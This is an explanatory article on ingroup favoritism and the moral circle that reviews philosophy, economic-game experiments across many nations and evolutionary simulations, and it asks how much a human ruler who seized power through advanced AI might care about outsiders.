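# Ingroup favoritism and how far human moral concern extends

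## What do ingroup favoritism and the moral circle mean?

Ingroup favoritism is the habit of treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. The group can be a family, a football club's supporters, a religion or a nation, and the better treatment can range from a warmer greeting to a share of one's income. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account for their own sake. It may include only the people of one's own village, or it may extend to foreigners, farm animals and people not yet born. A person can include outsiders in their moral circle and still favor their own group.

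That difference matters for the debate about power concentration, in which one person or a small group controls a society's future. Some writers expect that very capable AI could make this possible, because a ruler whose machines do the work and the fighting no longer needs people for either. Some of them are comforted that the ruler would at least be human. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives a reason for that comfort, which is that most people like ordinary human things such as happiness, love, games and friendship, though he leans tentatively toward thinking a human takeover would be worse. The online essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is more hopeful and predicts good results under most rulers. But ordinary human values may include caring little about outsiders. A ruler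 can value friendship and children but have his own friends and children in mind, and a great deal then depends on whether everyone else gets less or nothing.

### Ingroups and outgroups

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner's 1906 treatise on custom, *Folkways*. He pictured early society as small groups scattered over a territory. Members of a group (the "we-group" or in-group) live together in peace and under law, but their relation to all outsiders, the out-groups, is one of war and plunder, except where agreements have modified it. The terms no longer imply hostility. An ingroup is now any group a person belongs to, and an outgroup is any group the person does not belong to, so everyone has many of both. A French nurse at a nursing conference counts a Japanese colleague as an ingroup member, but may not do so while watching France play Japan.

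Sumner used "ethnocentrism" for the view in which "one's own group is the center of everything" and all other groups are rated by comparison with it. His examples include peoples whose name for themselves means "men" and the newspapers of France, Germany, Russia and the United States, which took their own country's civilizing mission for granted. *Who Coined the Concept of Ethnocentrism?* (Bizumic, 2014) showed from older sources that Ludwig Gumplowicz, one of the founders of sociology, had used the word in print by 1879, though textbooks usually credit Sumner with inventing it. Gumplowicz considered ethnocentrism a delusion similar to the belief that the Earth is at the center of the universe.

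Sumner also claimed that war with outsiders is what makes peace inside a group, because a quarrelling group would lose. Loyalty, sacrifice, hatred of outsiders and warlikeness, he wrote, "all grow together, common products of the same situation". If he was right, people cannot love their own group without hating outsiders. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He argued that attachment to one's own group comes first, and that the attitude to outsiders that goes with it can vary widely. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, agreed with Allport and described attitudes ranging from mild positivity through indifference and disdain to hatred. She also complained that researchers had been treating discrimination *for* one group and discrimination *against* another as two aspects of the same thing.

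Ingroup favoritism means treating ingroup members better than outgroup members, whether or not anyone in the outgroup comes to harm. Outgroup hostility means being willing to harm outgroup members, not just help them less. A manager who gives a job to an old schoolmate shows favoritism. The other candidates do not get the job, but the manager may wish them well. As Brewer points out, competition for a fixed prize does not show that the attitudes behind it are equally opposed. Someone who slashes a rival supporter's tires, with no gain to his own side, shows hostility. "Parochial altruism" combines favoritism and hostility at a personal cost, as when a man risks his life both to defend his village and to burn the next one. "National parochialism" is a narrower and milder term for cooperating more with people of one's own nation than with foreigners.

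### The moral circle

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image of a moral circle in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which argues that altruism began with kin and tribe and that reasoning can extend it further. Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, trace the idea to the historian W. E. H. Lecky. In 1869 Lecky described benevolent affections that at first include only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally the animal world. Edmund Burke had written in 1790 that love of "the little platoon" one belongs to is the first link in a chain leading to love of country and mankind.

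The usual diagram of the moral circle puts the self in the middle, surrounded by rings for family, friends, community, nation, all humans, all mammals, all living things and finally all things. Graham and colleagues add that two opposing forces act within a single person. Attachment, loyalty and a sense of duty to those close by pull concern inward, while compassion, fairness and a dislike of drawing the line anywhere push it outward. For example, a father who gives to a famine appeal on his way to buy his daughter a bicycle has felt both forces.

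A few definitions make the picture more exact. Moral concern is giving weight to a being's interests for that being's own sake. A farmer who keeps his cows healthy because healthy cows fetch a better price has shown no moral concern for them, whereas if he sits up at night with an old dog that will never work again, he probably has some for the dog. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter in fact, whether or not anyone recognizes it. Enslaved people were moral patients under laws that treated them as property. So the moral circle describes the person who does the caring, and a circle can be wrong by leaving moral patients out. Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. (To give a shrimp less weight because one thinks it feels less is a different judgment, and may or may not be correct.)

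The rings can misleadingly suggest one fixed order of concern, though many people would do more for their own dog than for a stranger abroad. They can also suggest that a being is either inside or outside the circle, when concern comes in degrees. Psychologists therefore use the term "moral expansiveness" for both how many kinds of beings a person includes and how much concern each receives.

### Four attitudes to an outsider

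Suppose a mother has one bowl of food, and her own child and a neighbor's child are equally hungry. Let *w* be the weight she gives to a gain for the neighbor's child, relative to the same gain for her own.

| Her attitude to the neighbor's child | *w* | With one bowl | With a second bowl that her own child does not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concern | 1 | Divides it or draws lots | Gives it to the neighbor's child |
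| Smaller but positive concern | Between 0 and 1 | Feeds her own | Gives it to the neighbor's child |
| No concern | 0 | Feeds her own | Has no reason to give it or to withhold it |
| Ill will | Below 0 | Feeds her own | Withholds it, even at some trouble to herself |

A mother with only one bowl of food will feed her own child whether she cares less about the neighbor's child, doesn't care at all, or wishes that child harm. Her choice shows that she is partial, but not whether the neighbor's child is inside her moral circle. What she does with a second bowl would show that. If her own child's welfare has a weight of 1, partiality means giving the neighbor's child a weight below 1 and exclusion means giving a weight of zero, so she can be partial without excluding the neighbor's child.

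She will give up something worth *C* to her own child to bring the neighbor's child a benefit *B* whenever *w* × *B* is larger than *C*. If the weight *w* is one tenth, the benefit has to be more than ten times what she gives up. As what she gives up shrinks toward nothing, any positive weight becomes enough, but a weight of zero never does. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* relies on this when it argues that someone with absolute power can be generous while giving up very little.

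Weights do not fully describe her moral concern, though. Most such mothers would not steal the neighbor's bowl, even if a second helping did their own child some good. At a weight of one tenth, the benefit to her child could easily outweigh the harm to the neighbor, so something else must be stopping her, presumably a rule against hurting people that she also applies to outsiders. A person can favor her own group when deciding whom to help and still refuse to harm outsiders. Without such a rule, indifference can be dangerous even when there is no hatred, as when someone builds a dam that floods an inhabited valley.

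### Is it right to put one's own first?

According to commonsense morality, favoring one's own group is often justified and can even be a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts two kinds of duty. People owe natural duties to all persons simply as persons. For example, if a man in a bar knows that the stranger beside him has poison in her drink, he must warn her, as must anyone else who knows. A special obligation depends on a relationship or a past act. If the man has promised a friend to remind her that she gave up alcohol for Lent, he is obligated to remind her because he made the promise.

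Defenders of partiality hold that the relationship itself gives a person a reason to favor someone. Suppose Peter can buy Mary a dinner she will enjoy. Her enjoyment is a reason for anyone who can buy it to do so, including Paul. But Peter is also her friend, which gives him a further reason that Paul lacks (philosophers call it agent-relative). Philosophers disagree about where this further reason comes from. *The ethics of partiality* (Lange, 2022) lists three main candidates: the special value of a person's projects, of personal relationships, or of the individuals themselves.

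Impartialists reply that a friend's well-being is worth no more than a stranger's. Consequentialist impartialists add that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. On this view, parents can still have reason to give their own children special care. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that natural affections guide people to do good to those around them, and that stifling those affections would leave little from which a wider benevolence could grow. People also tend to be better at helping those they know. But these arguments justify favoritism only as a means to the most good, so they fail when helping a stranger would do more. If someone can give a friend *x* units of good or a stranger *x* + 1, with no side effects, by this standard she ought to choose the stranger.

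Many people find that unacceptable. In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton tried to soften it by suggesting that a good consequentialist should cultivate the dispositions of a loving friend, which do more good over a lifetime even though they sometimes lead to a worse act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes friendship a constant source of wrongdoing, even if the wrongdoing is blameless. Defenders of partiality also face the awkward question of why an outsider should receive less than other people merely because she happens to lack the right relationships.

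Her question is hardest when the favored group is a nation. Special duties to compatriots are more controversial than other forms of partiality because the relationship is fairly impersonal and most compatriots never meet, according to an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2023). Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, defends such duties. He argues that national communities have value in themselves and sustain shared projects such as democracy and social justice, but that partiality must be balanced against human rights everywhere, including the duty to refrain from harm. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, restates the impartial view against critics such as Raymond Gastil, who had objected to the "flatness" of Singer's "map of obligation and responsibility". In terms of the mother and her two bowls, Miller and Singer disagree about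 whether a weight below 1 can be right, but neither defends a weight of zero.

### Two games and a unit of measurement

Researchers often study favoritism by having people play games for money instead of asking them about it. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each receive $10 and decide, without talking, whether to keep it or pass it to the other. The experimenter doubles any money passed. If both pass, each ends with $20, and if both keep, each ends with $10. If only one passes, that player ends with nothing and the other has $30. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if they both passed than if they both kept. Experimenters can tell players which group their partner belongs to and see whether they cooperate more with members of their own group.

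Players who pass money to insiders more often may care more about them, or may just expect them to pass it back. The dictator game removes the second motive. One player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much, if any, to give to a recipient, who can only accept. A purely selfish dictator therefore keeps all of it.

In a variant of the dictator game, the dictator divides the money between two other people, such as a neighbor and a foreigner. Economists use such choices to measure moral universalism, which means treating socially distant people as generously as close ones. This is a fixed-budget measure, in which more for one target leaves less for the others. It can't distinguish somebody who cares a little less about the foreigner from somebody who does not care at all if both give everything to the neighbor. Open ratings avoid this problem because people judge each target separately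 and can rate all of them high, but a high rating requires no sacrifice.

To compare results across games and currencies, researchers often convert them into an effect size called *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual values spread around their average). If dictators give insiders $6 on average and outsiders $5, with a standard deviation of $2.50, *d* is 1 divided by 2.5, or 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At a *d* of 0.4, the two sets of gifts still overlap a lot. If they follow bell curves, a randomly chosen gift to an insider is larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outsider about 61 times in 100. Because *d* measures only the gap between the averages, not how large the averages are, average gifts of $6 and $5 give the same *d* as average gifts of $1 and nothing, provided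 the standard deviation is the same.

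## How strong is favoritism toward one's own group, and is it found everywhere?

Tajfel and Turner (1979) argued that competition between groups is often enough to make people discriminate, but that people will also discriminate without it. Psychologists had once expected favoritism to need a cause, such as a prize that only one group could win. In Muzafer Sherif's studies at boys' holiday camps, the camp authorities arranged a contest of that kind. The evidence for discrimination without competition came from experiments that Henri Tajfel had published in 1970 and 1971, in which group membership meant almost nothing.

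### Groups with nothing in them

In one of these experiments, according to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, high school boys came to Tajfel's laboratory for what they thought was a study of artistic taste and looked at paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy which painter he had preferred, but they had actually sorted the boys into groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group, and the groups never met or did anything together.

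Each boy then divided small amounts of money between other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He did this by choosing one column from a printed table, and he could never give anything to himself. These are five of the thirteen columns in one such table (the numbers are points worth a fraction of a penny):

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a member of his own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
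| To a member of the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| His own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

A boy who wanted the most for his own group would choose the right-hand column, which also gives the two recipients the most between them. The left-hand column gives his own group 12 fewer points, and its only attraction is that it gives the other group 24 fewer. According to the revision guide Save My Exams, the boys aimed for the biggest gap in their own group's favor, often accepting a lower joint total. They also cared about fairness, and Tajfel described their choices as a compromise between fairness and loyalty to their group.

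Someone who pays to make an outsider worse off puts a negative weight on the outsider's welfare. But the stakes were pennies, and a boy trying to make sense of an odd task had only the group labels to go on. The basic result has held up well. By the mid-1980s, Lemyre counted more than 20 experiments in which merely sorting people into groups led them to favor their own, though only "under certain conditions".

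### What the average comes to

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the experiments in which people could give something up to benefit a member of their own group or an outsider. People cooperated more with members of their own group (average effect size *d* = 0.32).

Suppose again that gifts to insiders and to outsiders follow bell curves with the same spread, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its middle. The two curves then overlap by 2Φ(−*d*/2), which is about 87% for a *d* of 0.32. A randomly chosen gift to an insider would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outsider with probability Φ(*d*/√2), or about 59%, compared with 50% if there were no favoritism. So it would be hard to guess from a single gift whether it went to an insider, but the difference would add up over thousands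 of gifts.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the game. Balliet and colleagues found a *d* of 0.19 in dictator games and 0.42 in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's earnings depend on what the others do. Favoritism was also stronger when both partners knew each other's group than when only one did. This is what one would expect if people help insiders partly because they expect help in return. A ruler who needs nothing back from anyone is in the dictator's position, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how much he would favor his own group.

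Real social divisions need not produce more favoritism than divisions created in a laboratory. In *Did the Outbreak of COVID-19 … Increase In-Group Bias in the United States?*, Grimalda, Murtin and colleagues (2026) had about 2,200 Americans play trust games for real money, in samples that matched the country by gender, age and income. In a trust game, one player may send money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. The players knew whether each partner was White, African American or Hispanic. In 2017 they sent about 18 cents more, out of $10, to partners from their own ethnic group. In the summer of 2020 they sent about 10 cents more, though the drop may be due to chance. Eighteen cents is 0.06 of a standard deviation in this sample, while a *d* of 0.32 would have been nearly a dollar.

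Children favor their own groups too. *Does parochial cooperation exist in childhood and adolescence?* (Lazić, Purić and Krstić, 2021) combined 20 studies of 5,268 people aged 3 to 19 in 12 countries and found a *d* of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.38. At the bottom of that range, a random gift to an insider would be larger than a random gift to an outsider 52 times in 100, which is almost no favoritism. At the top, it would be larger 61 times in 100, slightly more often than for adults.

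Lazić and colleagues found no sign that favoritism grows with age, which counts somewhat against the idea that children gradually learn it from adults. But many of the original studies grouped wide age ranges together, which could hide a trend. Children also showed more favoritism in dictator-type games than in games where the players depend on each other, the reverse of the adult pattern. If adults favor their own group largely because they expect something in return, children seem to have some other reason.

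### From seventeen societies to forty-two nations

Most of the early experiments took place in rich Western countries, often with students, so they could not show whether favoritism is common to humanity or specific to the kind of people they studied. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, had more than 3,000 people in 17 countries play trust games for money. Each partner came from the player's own country, another country or a country the experimenters did not name. In some rounds the player's reputation was at stake.

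People trusted compatriots more and returned more to them. Men discriminated more than women. Players became more cooperative toward both foreigners and compatriots when their reputation was at stake. The researchers also tested three theories about why some societies should show more favoritism than others, based on material security, religiosity and the threat of infectious disease, and found no support for any of them.

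The main comparison set compatriots against a combined group of foreigners and unidentified strangers, and people had trusted the strangers least. Carsten De Dreu, who had co-written the 2014 meta-analysis, argued in *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations* (2018) that the results had little to do with groups. He suggested that people hesitate to trust somebody they know nothing about, and that any information, even a foreign nationality, makes the partner seem more like a person. The experimenters replied that this might explain why people trusted foreigners more than strangers, but not why they trusted compatriots more than foreigners. Their argument is stronger, but De Dreu's point is a reason for caution about any figure that combines foreigners and strangers, as the next study's figures do.

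That much larger study, *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), recruited 18,411 people through online survey panels in December 2018, from nations that together hold about 73% of the world's population. Each person made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and never learned what the partners did. In this version they could give away any number of their 10 units, and whatever they gave doubled as usual. Each unit was worth two and a half minutes of work at the average wage in their country. Four of the 12 partners were compatriots, four were foreigners and four had no stated nationality. For half of the decisions, participants believed their choices would appear on a public website under a nickname.

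People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. The average *d* was 0.22. Here are eight of the nations:

| Nation | Average share of the 10 units given away | Favoritism toward compatriots (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 47% | 0.44 |
| Canada | 45% | 0.40 |
| China | 36% | 0.38 |
| United States | 48% | 0.23 |
| India | 37% | 0.20 |
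| Japan | 34% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 41% | 0.06 |
| Peru | 44% | 0.05 |

Overall generosity was not linked to favoritism here. Venezuelans and Peruvians gave away similar amounts, but Venezuelans favored compatriots far more. The Japanese gave the least, but favored compatriots slightly less than average.

Romano and colleagues emphasize how little the nations differ, which is partly fair. With about 400 people in most countries, chance alone would typically shift a nation's *d* by 0.05 or more, so much of the order in the middle of the ranking is uninformative. But the gap between Venezuela and Peru is too large to be due to chance, and a *d* of 0.05 is very weak favoritism.

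Romano and colleagues could not explain why favoritism differed between nations. Several theories predict less favoritism where courts and governments work well, because people can then deal safely with strangers, or where a world religion preaches wider cooperation. Others predict more where infectious disease makes outsiders dangerous, where kinship ties are intense, or where people rarely form new relationships. The study found no significant link between favoritism and any of these factors. Culturally distant nations were as similar in their favoritism as culturally close ones. Making choices public did not change favoritism either, which counts against the idea that people favor compatriots only to look good. How much people gave to partners in general did vary with institutions and norms, so the measures of national differences could detect some differences in behavior.

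Participants expected more from compatriots than from others, and those who expected more also favored compatriots more. Part of the 0.22 may therefore reflect confidence that a compatriot will give, rather than concern for his welfare.

### Who took part, and what they knew

In most countries the money was imaginary. Romano and colleagues tested whether this mattered by paying a random half of the participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and payment made no difference to favoritism. They worried more that participants who see their partner's nationality change from one round to the next may guess the purpose of the study and play along. Payment should make participants less willing to play along, so since it made no difference, they think this problem had little effect on the results.

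The sample is a harder problem because, although the researchers balanced it by age, gender and income, an online panel can only include people who are online and willing to answer surveys. This excludes people such as herders without phones and old women who can't read, who may differ most from the rest. The average Nigerian, Kenyan and Pakistani participant was about 30, and only a quarter of the Pakistanis were women. Nigerians and Kenyans answered in English. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that research in less industrialized societies has found larger differences in favoritism, though those studies often used other games, such as dividing money between an insider and an outsider.

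Participants also knew only a partner's nationality. Gereke and Ruedin (2023), in *Shared Nationality in Social Exchange*, instead gave people in the United States, South Africa and Switzerland written descriptions of an exchange, and found that shared nationality produced no favoritism in any of them. Romano and colleagues had found some in both the United States and South Africa. One possible reason for the difference is that nationality matters less when people have other information, as they usually do outside a laboratory. But people who only read about an exchange have nothing at stake, so the null result does not outweigh the results of the games.

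Bader and Keuschnigg (2020), in *Bounded Solidarity in Cross-National Encounters*, ran an online experiment with 1,674 people from 109 countries and again found consistent favoritism. Participants also shared more with partners from poor countries, even though they trusted those partners less. So people can favor their own group and still respond to an outsider's need, as we would expect if they gave outsiders' welfare some positive weight.

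### Harder on compatriots

Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, found that people fight compatriots more than foreigners. They had predicted the opposite, as one would expect if people are kinder to compatriots.

They used a contest between an attacker and a defender, who each receive 10 units and secretly decide how many to put into a pool. Whatever goes into the pool is lost. If the attacker puts in more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender held back. Otherwise both keep what they have left. For example, if the attacker puts in 5 and the defender 3, the attacker takes the defender's remaining 7 and ends with 12, leaving the defender with nothing. If neither had put in anything, they would have had 20 between them.

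In 51 countries, 12,863 people each made 27 decisions as attacker and 27 as defender, for real money. They put more into both attack and defense against compatriots than against foreigners and strangers, and this was true in every country. As a result, they earned less from these contests. Behavioral ecologists call this pattern the nasty neighbor effect, after animals such as banded mongooses that react more aggressively to neighbors than to strangers.

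Romano and colleagues repeated the contest with 552 people from four ethnic communities in Nairobi. Participants again spent more against members of their own community, but the difference was significant only for defense. It was no smaller between the Luo and the Kikuyu, who have a history of violence, than between two communities with a more peaceful past. Among 401 people in the United Kingdom, the effect appeared in both attack and defense. In another British sample, people trusted compatriots more in a trust game but also attacked them harder in the contest.

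The likely explanation is that people compete mostly with their compatriots. A nurse in Leeds competes with other people in Britain for a promotion or a flat, and hardly ever with anyone in Peru. British participants who felt that they competed more with compatriots than with foreigners also showed a stronger nasty neighbor effect. These are correlations, however, and when the researchers tried to create rivalry inside artificial groups by offering a bonus to the top earner, the bonus had no effect. Participants in that experiment could pay to reduce someone else's earnings, and rank did affect how they treated each group. They reduced lower earners' earnings more in their own group than in the other group, but reduced higher earners' earnings more in the other group.

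The effect has limits. People were just as likely to put in nothing against a compatriot as against a foreigner, so group membership affected how hard they fought more than whether they fought. The effect did not appear when British participants could choose whether to compete against someone from their own political side or the other. Nations and ethnic communities are also huge groups of mostly anonymous people, so the results don't show that people are nastier to their friends and families. Still, someone who gives more to compatriots than to foreigners may well compete harder against them too.

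### A third who favor outsiders?

Romano, Gross and De Dreu also reanalyzed the 42-nation data, sorting participants by how they treated compatriots compared with everyone else. They classed 48% (8,577 people) as favoring compatriots, 32% (5,736) as favoring foreigners and strangers, and 20% (3,714) as not discriminating. They called the second group "nasty neighbors" as well, although the worst a person can do to a compatriot in a prisoner's dilemma is give them less.

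Fewer than half of the participants favored their own group, which, taken at face value, is strong evidence against the idea that everyone does. But each person made only 12 choices, and people don't choose with perfect consistency. Someone might give one compatriot 6 units and the next one 4 for no reason. If the averages must match exactly for a person to count as not discriminating, as the three categories suggest, one such arbitrary difference is enough to move someone into one of the other two categories.

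Of the 14,313 people who favored one side or the other, 8,577 favored compatriots. If nobody had any real preference, about 7,157 would have done so, give or take 120. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the lean toward compatriots is real.

It is much harder to say whether the 32% really prefer outsiders. Suppose every participant gives compatriots 0.3 units more on average, but each choice also varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 units. The study compared the average of four gifts to compatriots with the average of eight gifts to others, so the random part of that difference has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1/4 + 1/8), or about 1.22 units. Because this is about four times the preference itself, about 40% of people would appear to favor outsiders by chance. Among the participants who leaned either way, the actual figure was 40%, so the same split could arise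 even if everyone mildly preferred compatriots.

The 2 units of noise are an assumption, but a plausible one. Romano, Sutter and colleagues report that favoritism varied between people of the same nation with a standard deviation of 1.25, almost exactly what this much noise would produce. If their figure comes from a statistical model that had already removed some of the noise, people really differ more than they do in the imaginary world.

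Some of the differences between people must be real, because in the British sample that played both games, those who identified more strongly with their nation showed more favoritism in trust. In the 42-nation data, favoritism was slightly stronger among men and slightly weaker among the better educated. Rachel Kranton and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who favor members of their own political party also tend to favor members of arbitrary laboratory groups, while others favor neither. A good test would be whether the people who favored outsiders when their choices were public did so again in private. Until someone has run that test, 32% is better read as a rough upper limit than as a count.

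Measurement noise also weakens another conclusion of the nasty neighbor study. Romano, Gross and De Dreu found that people who were more partial in the trust game were neither more nor less likely to be nasty neighbors in the contest, and inferred that the two tendencies are separate. But each participant made only one attack decision against an identified compatriot. A single choice is a poor measure of a person's tendencies, and poor measurement can make related traits look unrelated.

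The 20% who did not discriminate are classified more reliably, since exact equality across 12 choices is unlikely unless a person gave everyone the same amount on purpose. They were not necessarily generous, because this group would include anyone who kept all 10 units every time, as well as anyone who always gave everything away, regardless of whether the recipient was a compatriot or a foreigner.

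### In what sense universal?

In 1991 the anthropologist Donald Brown published *Human Universals*, a survey of traits that ethnographers had found in every society they knew of. His list includes distinguishing the ingroup from outgroups and favoring it. Brown's evidence covers many small and remote societies that online panels can't reach. But ethnographers describe the customs of a people as a whole, so a custom can be universal in his sense even if many individuals ignore it. The list also doesn't record how strong the bias is, so a society with a very slight bias (a *d* of 0.05) would count the same as one at war with all its neighbors.

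The 17-society study used the word more loosely. Its significance statement, which Bownds (2017) reprinted in the blog post *trust and cooperation across societies*, warns of a "strong human universal toward parochial altruism". This seems to mean favoritism alone, since the study found more desire to help insiders than to harm outsiders. The statement adds that every society has people whose cooperation crosses group boundaries. Both claims can be true if the first is about averages.

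The claim that people favor their own group on average is well supported for modern nations. The average participant favored compatriots in all 42 nations studied, including countries as different as Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, though almost always by a small amount.

The evidence that ingroup favoritism exists in every kind of society is weaker. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, start from the observation that populations differ reliably in how much they favor family, friends and neighbors over strangers. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, conclude that parochial altruism is not ubiquitous and depends on local conditions, such as whether people feel that another group has treated them unfairly. These findings contradict the 42-nation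 study less directly than they may seem to, because favoring a cousin over a stranger is different from favoring a compatriot over a foreigner, and parochial altruism includes hostility, which a prisoner's dilemma hardly measures. Brown may be right that some bias exists in every society, but nobody has measured it with the same game in enough small societies to say how large it is or whether it is ever absent.

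Not everyone favors their own group. About a fifth of the participants treated everyone alike, and noise cannot easily explain this. Favoritism toward compatriots also differs far more between people than between nations. The standard deviation is 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so only about 1% of the variance lies between nations. If half of the variance within nations were noise, that share would still be only about 2%. Because a ruler is an individual, his nationality would be almost no help in predicting how much he favors his own people.

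## Why do people favor their own group, and does it involve hostility toward others?

Mild favoritism toward one's own group could have different causes. Some evolutionary theorists think that generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders evolved together, because groups whose members helped each other and fought outsiders replaced other groups. If so, people who favor their own group may also have inherited some readiness to harm outsiders. Other explanations don't require hostility. Favoritism might have spread because people tended to live near relatives, or people might favor their own group because they expect help from its members.

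### Generosity and war

Parochial altruism combines generosity toward one's own group with hostility toward outsiders. Each trait seems to put the individual at a disadvantage. Someone who gives to his neighbors ends up with less than a neighbor who takes and never gives, and someone who is hostile to outsiders can't trade with them or turn to them in a drought. Natural selection ought to remove both traits, but Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a computer simulation to show how the two could survive together.

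They simulated 20 groups of foragers, with 26 people of the same generation in each. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant, and children inherit these traits from their parents. An altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares equally, so the altruist's own share is less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person on the other side. Suppose half of a group is altruistic and it meets a group that is 80% tolerant. These are the payoffs, in thousandths:

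| Type | Share of the common benefit | Cost of altruism | Gain from peaceful contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerant altruist | 10 | −10 | 21 | 21 |
| Parochial nonaltruist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |

People with higher payoffs have more children, so in peacetime tolerant nonaltruists gradually replace everyone else.

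War changes this. If fractions *f*₁ and *f*₂ of two groups are tolerant, a meeting between them turns hostile with probability 1 − *f*₁*f*₂, which is 36% if both groups are 80% tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochial nonaltruists will not risk their lives for the group. Evenly matched groups avoid battle, so the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters.

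In Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), if half of one group and 30% of another are fighters, the chance of war between them is 20%. The group with more fighters would win 60% of such wars and draw the rest. Either way, about 14% of the fighters on both sides die. After a victory, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take their places.

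Altruism and parochialism, or hostility toward other groups, cannot spread separately. Tolerant altruists do not fight, so nothing makes up for what they lose by helping others. Parochial nonaltruists give up the gains from contact with other groups and provoke conflicts that they leave others to fight. But a group with many parochial altruists can destroy and replace neighboring groups, which spreads both traits, even though most of its fighters would have had more children as some other type.

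The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people are parochial altruists and about three quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can switch between the two states in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War kills 3.6% of the population per generation in the warlike state, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

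Choi and Bowles's model shows that generosity toward one's own group and hostility toward outsiders could have evolved together, and they claim no more than that. They acknowledge that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, and that upbringing can redirect or override parochialism. The mechanism also weakens as groups get larger or more people move between them.

### Four colors on a grid

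Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod produced favoritism from much simpler assumptions in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Their agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares and can see only each other's tag, which is one of four colors. They have no memory, so they can't repay a favor or avoid a cheat. Each agent inherits its color and two rules, one for whether to help neighbors of its own color and one for whether to help neighbors of other colors. It may therefore help everyone, nobody, only its own color (the ethnocentric strategy) or only other colors.

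In each round, a newcomer with random traits arrives on an empty square. Every agent starts the round with a 12% chance of reproducing, and then helps or ignores each of its up to four neighbors. Giving help lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the recipient's by 3. Each agent then has the resulting chance of reproducing, if there is an empty square next to it for the child. Children inherit their parent's traits, apart from rare mutations. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

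After 2,000 rounds, about 76% of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Ethnocentrism spreads because children settle beside their parents, so neighbors of the same color are usually relatives who follow the same rules. In the middle of an ethnocentric patch, an agent helps four neighbors and receives help from four, which gives it a 20% chance of reproducing (12 − 4 + 12). An agent there that helped nobody would have a 24% chance. But its children would help nobody either, and once they surrounded it, its chance would fall to 12%.

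Ethnocentric agents also have an advantage at the borders between patches. Suppose one has three neighbors of its own color and a fourth from a differently colored patch where everyone helps everyone. It helps three neighbors and receives help from all four, which gives it a 21% chance of reproducing. The neighbor across the border helps four and receives help from three, which gives it a 17% chance, so the ethnocentric patch tends to expand over time.

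Agents in this model can withhold help but cannot harm each other, so favoritism can evolve without hostility. It is less clear that favoritism keeps the agents cooperating. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) found that more cooperation evolved when the model had no groups, and that the original results depended on assumptions about geography. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) concluded that the minimal cognition of such agents can help maintain cooperation but does not create it.

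### Help from those who will help back

Both simulations are about how a tendency might have spread among people's ancestors, but a living person who favors his own group need not be thinking about war or relatives. Tajfel and Turner proposed, in their social identity theory, that people base part of their self-respect on the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. This would explain why people favor even groups that an experimenter just made up.

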